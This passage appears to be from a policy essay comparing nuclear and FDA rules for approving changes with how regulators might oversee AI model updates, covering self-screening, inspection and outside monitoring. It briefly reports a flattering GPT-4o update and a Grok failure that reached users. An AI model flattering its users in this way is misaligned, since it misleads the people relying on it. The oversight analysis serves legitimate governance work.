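Software teams already log most changes automatically, so AI developers could produce better records than many power plants. A rule would have to require them to record why each update did not need review, and give someone outside the company the right to read those reasons. Summaries every two years would be useless for models that developers replace within months, but monthly summaries would be feasible.

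If a developer kept every released version of its model, an inspector could also run the old and new versions side by side a year after an update, using tests that did not exist when the update went out. An NRC inspector cannot do this with steam generators once the licensee has scrapped the old ones. By testing a random sample of screened-out updates this way, the regulator could estimate the error rate of screening, which the NRC has never been able to do. Inspectors would need legal access to the models, and neither California nor New York provides for routine inspection.

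### Changes the FDA approves in advance

Medical devices provide the closest working precedent. A December 2022 law lets a manufacturer ask the FDA to approve a set of future changes along with the device, in a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer needs no new application for changes consistent with it.

The FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI devices recommends a plan with three parts:

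1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. It also states whether software will apply them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

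FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current version, keeps this structure. Before each change, the manufacturer checks that the plan lists the change and that the protocol has been followed exactly. If both are true, the manufacturer can release the change and file the records. Otherwise, it probably needs a new application. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek to seize it.

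One of the agency's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the share of real emergencies that the software detects stays within a set margin of the original figure. If a retrained model meets this condition, the manufacturer can release it to hospitals without a new application. In a second scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

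Another example resembles criterion (viii). A manufacturer retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to measure the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The manufacturer needs a new application even though the FDA had approved the retraining.

The alarm example also avoids the nuclear rule's moving baseline. Suppose the original software detects 90 percent of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points (the numbers are invented). Comparing every version with the original would keep the detection rate at 88 percent or higher, whereas comparing each version with the last would let five updates lower it to 80 percent. The statute applies a similar principle when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a device by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. The manufacturer must compare it with the version of the older device that the FDA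 cleared, before any changes under the plan. An AI rule could easily do the same.

Manufacturers use these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The updated version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, on patients whose data had not been used in training. The developers also had to show that it did no worse than the previous version for particular patient groups.

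But most manufacturers have not asked for one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted plans in 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorized in 2024 (about 17 percent). An earlier study, *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024), found that only six devices reported retraining, although the FDA had approved more than 500 AI submissions by 2022. So the FDA has much less experience with delegated changes than the NRC, whose licensees complete tens of thousands of screenings a year.

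Under 50.59, a nuclear licensee may make any change that stays under the thresholds without prior approval, while a change control plan lets a device manufacturer make only the changes it lists. The FDA recommends keeping the list short and specific, and the device must keep its intended use. A general-purpose AI assistant has no comparably narrow use. A plan could cover retraining a filter on newly discovered attacks or moving the model to different chips. It would not suit two months of training on programming tasks, because the developer could not list what the model might learn.

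The FDA has not settled how to treat such systems. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the paper contains 26 questions, some about agents, and is not guidance. According to *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), the underlying problem is that regulators designed approval for products that stay fixed, but some medical agents will keep changing after release.

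### The EU's exception for planned changes

The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk AI systems, such as many medical ones. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the act's requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the provider needs no new assessment for changes that it defined during the first one and recorded in its technical documentation.

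*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* also notes that the act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. A provider might write "periodic retraining to improve performance" and claim that this covers almost any change. The FDA's recommendation to link each change to a specific test, with pass marks fixed in advance, leaves less room for such broad claims. The European Commission's separate proposal to reform medical device law would also add change control plans to that law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* objects that such plans cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee, and that foreseeing changes is often impossible for the most innovative systems.

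### The case for letting developers screen their own updates

The first argument for letting developers screen their own changes is volume. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 changes a year to its weights, instructions, tools and safeguards, and an outside review takes three people two weeks. Reviewing every change would occupy about 130 people full time for that one company. If the developer screened its own changes and sent 2 percent of them to the regulator, fewer than three full-time reviewers could handle the work. These numbers are all invented, but the ratio matters more than the totals. The regulator could then spend more than two weeks on each large change.

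Delay can also do harm. A developer that discovers a new jailbreak should not have to wait for permission to block it. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* reports that the cost of reassessment often leads European manufacturers to sell AI devices that never change, even though their accuracy may decline as patients and clinical practice change. In its draft guidance on change control plans for devices generally, the FDA argues that the plans speed up improvements and may also reduce its own workload.

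Developers also know more than anyone else about their models, including what was in the training data, which tests gave odd results and what the last update broke. An outside reviewer would have to learn most of this from them. This knowledge doesn't guarantee a correct judgment, since the licensee and its supplier at San Onofre had the best information available and still got the flow wrong. But it is a reason to have the developer make the first judgment and to require the developer to write it down.

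### Objections

Self-screening means very little without an approved baseline, because a developer would compare each update with a document that it wrote itself and can revise. AI models lack that baseline for now, but this is a problem with the order of steps more than with self-screening itself. The NRC licensed plants first and let licensees change them afterward. An AI regulator could likewise review one version of a model thoroughly and let the developer screen only the updates to that version.

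Commercial pressure is harder to address. Nuclear licensees feel it too, as Millstone's early unloading showed, but a utility rarely loses customers to a rival because it spent two more weeks on a safety review, whereas an AI developer might. Formal procedures do not remove the temptation to rush the review. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites research finding that nuclear governance in Japan before the Fukushima accident encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while companies complied on paper. A regulator could require that the people who screen updates do not report to the people who sell them, protect employees who object, and punish missing records even when no harm followed. These measures would help only if the fines were large enough to matter to a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

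Qualified inspectors are scarce, and AI companies can outbid a government for them. Hatz describes proposals to divide the work, with private auditors checking a company's governance and security and only a public body running safety-critical tests of models. AI could also do some of the reading. A presentation on the NRC's website describes splitting a 50.59 screening among several AI agents with narrow tasks, followed by the same peer checks and independent verification as for human work. This could help a small staff review more, although an AI inspector might have the same blind spots as the model it was inspecting.

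Inspection may also come too late. The NRC may not read about a change until two years after a licensee makes it, while OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o reached its users in two days. Releasing an update to a small share of users first, and keeping the old version ready, would limit many kinds of harm. In its guidance, the FDA likewise asks manufacturers whether they have a plan for returning devices to an earlier version. But nobody can take back published weights, or advice that has already helped someone build a weapon. Updates that could cause irreversible harm should need prior approval, even if no other criterion requires it.

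The last objection weakens the analogy most. A better pump has no adverse effect, so a nuclear licensee can screen it out. A model that programs better also writes better malware, and the improvement is the reason for the update. If greater capability counts as an adverse effect, almost every update worth making will need approval, and self-screening will be of little use. But if it does not count, the rule will not cover the main source of new danger.

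As a partial answer, the regulator could accept a safety case that holds up to a stated level of capability, with specified safeguards, and let the developer update the model freely below that level. The valve that must close within 10 seconds works this way, since the licensee can make changes that slow it without prior approval as long as it still meets the limit. But tests of dangerous capabilities are less certain than timing a valve, and a developer might discover only after an update that the model had passed the approved level. The arrangement would therefore suit a model well below that level. For the most capable models, self-screening would probably cover only maintenance, such as retraining filters and fixing faults.

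### Rival approaches

A government could instead require approval for every major release, so that outside reviewers examine the models most likely to bring new dangers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a blueprint, published by one leading developer in June 2026, that would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, as the main public evaluator of such models. But the government would still have to define "major", and somebody would have to decide how to handle all other updates. The Grok and GPT-4o failures both came from updates that few people would have called major.

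With continuous outside monitoring, no one would have to predict which updates matter. Monitors would test the model in public use every week and look for changes in its behavior, whether or not the developer had announced any. They could also compare it with the version from a year earlier and catch a slow decline that no single review would show. Monitoring would work best for frequent, visible problems such as flattery. It would work poorly for rare disasters, which give few warnings, and it would start only after the public was exposed. Monitors would also need access to private conversations to see how people use the model.

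The third alternative is to regulate the developer as a whole, through its security, staffing, internal controls and willingness to report mistakes. RAND sets out four versions for AI security: standards that the government enforces, government authorization of companies that supply federal agencies, certification by an industry consortium, and self-regulation with closer government help. Rules like these could cover models that a company uses only internally, which a rule about public releases would miss. They also address the quality of the engineering that every screening depends on. But a well-run company can still release a bad update, and certifying the company would not identify which update is bad.

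Nuclear regulation uses versions of all three alongside 50.59. The NRC licenses the plant, stations inspectors there and enforces quality assurance rules on the licensee. Self-approval is an exception within that system, so if a government adopted it for AI without the rest, there would be no approval requirement to make an exception to.
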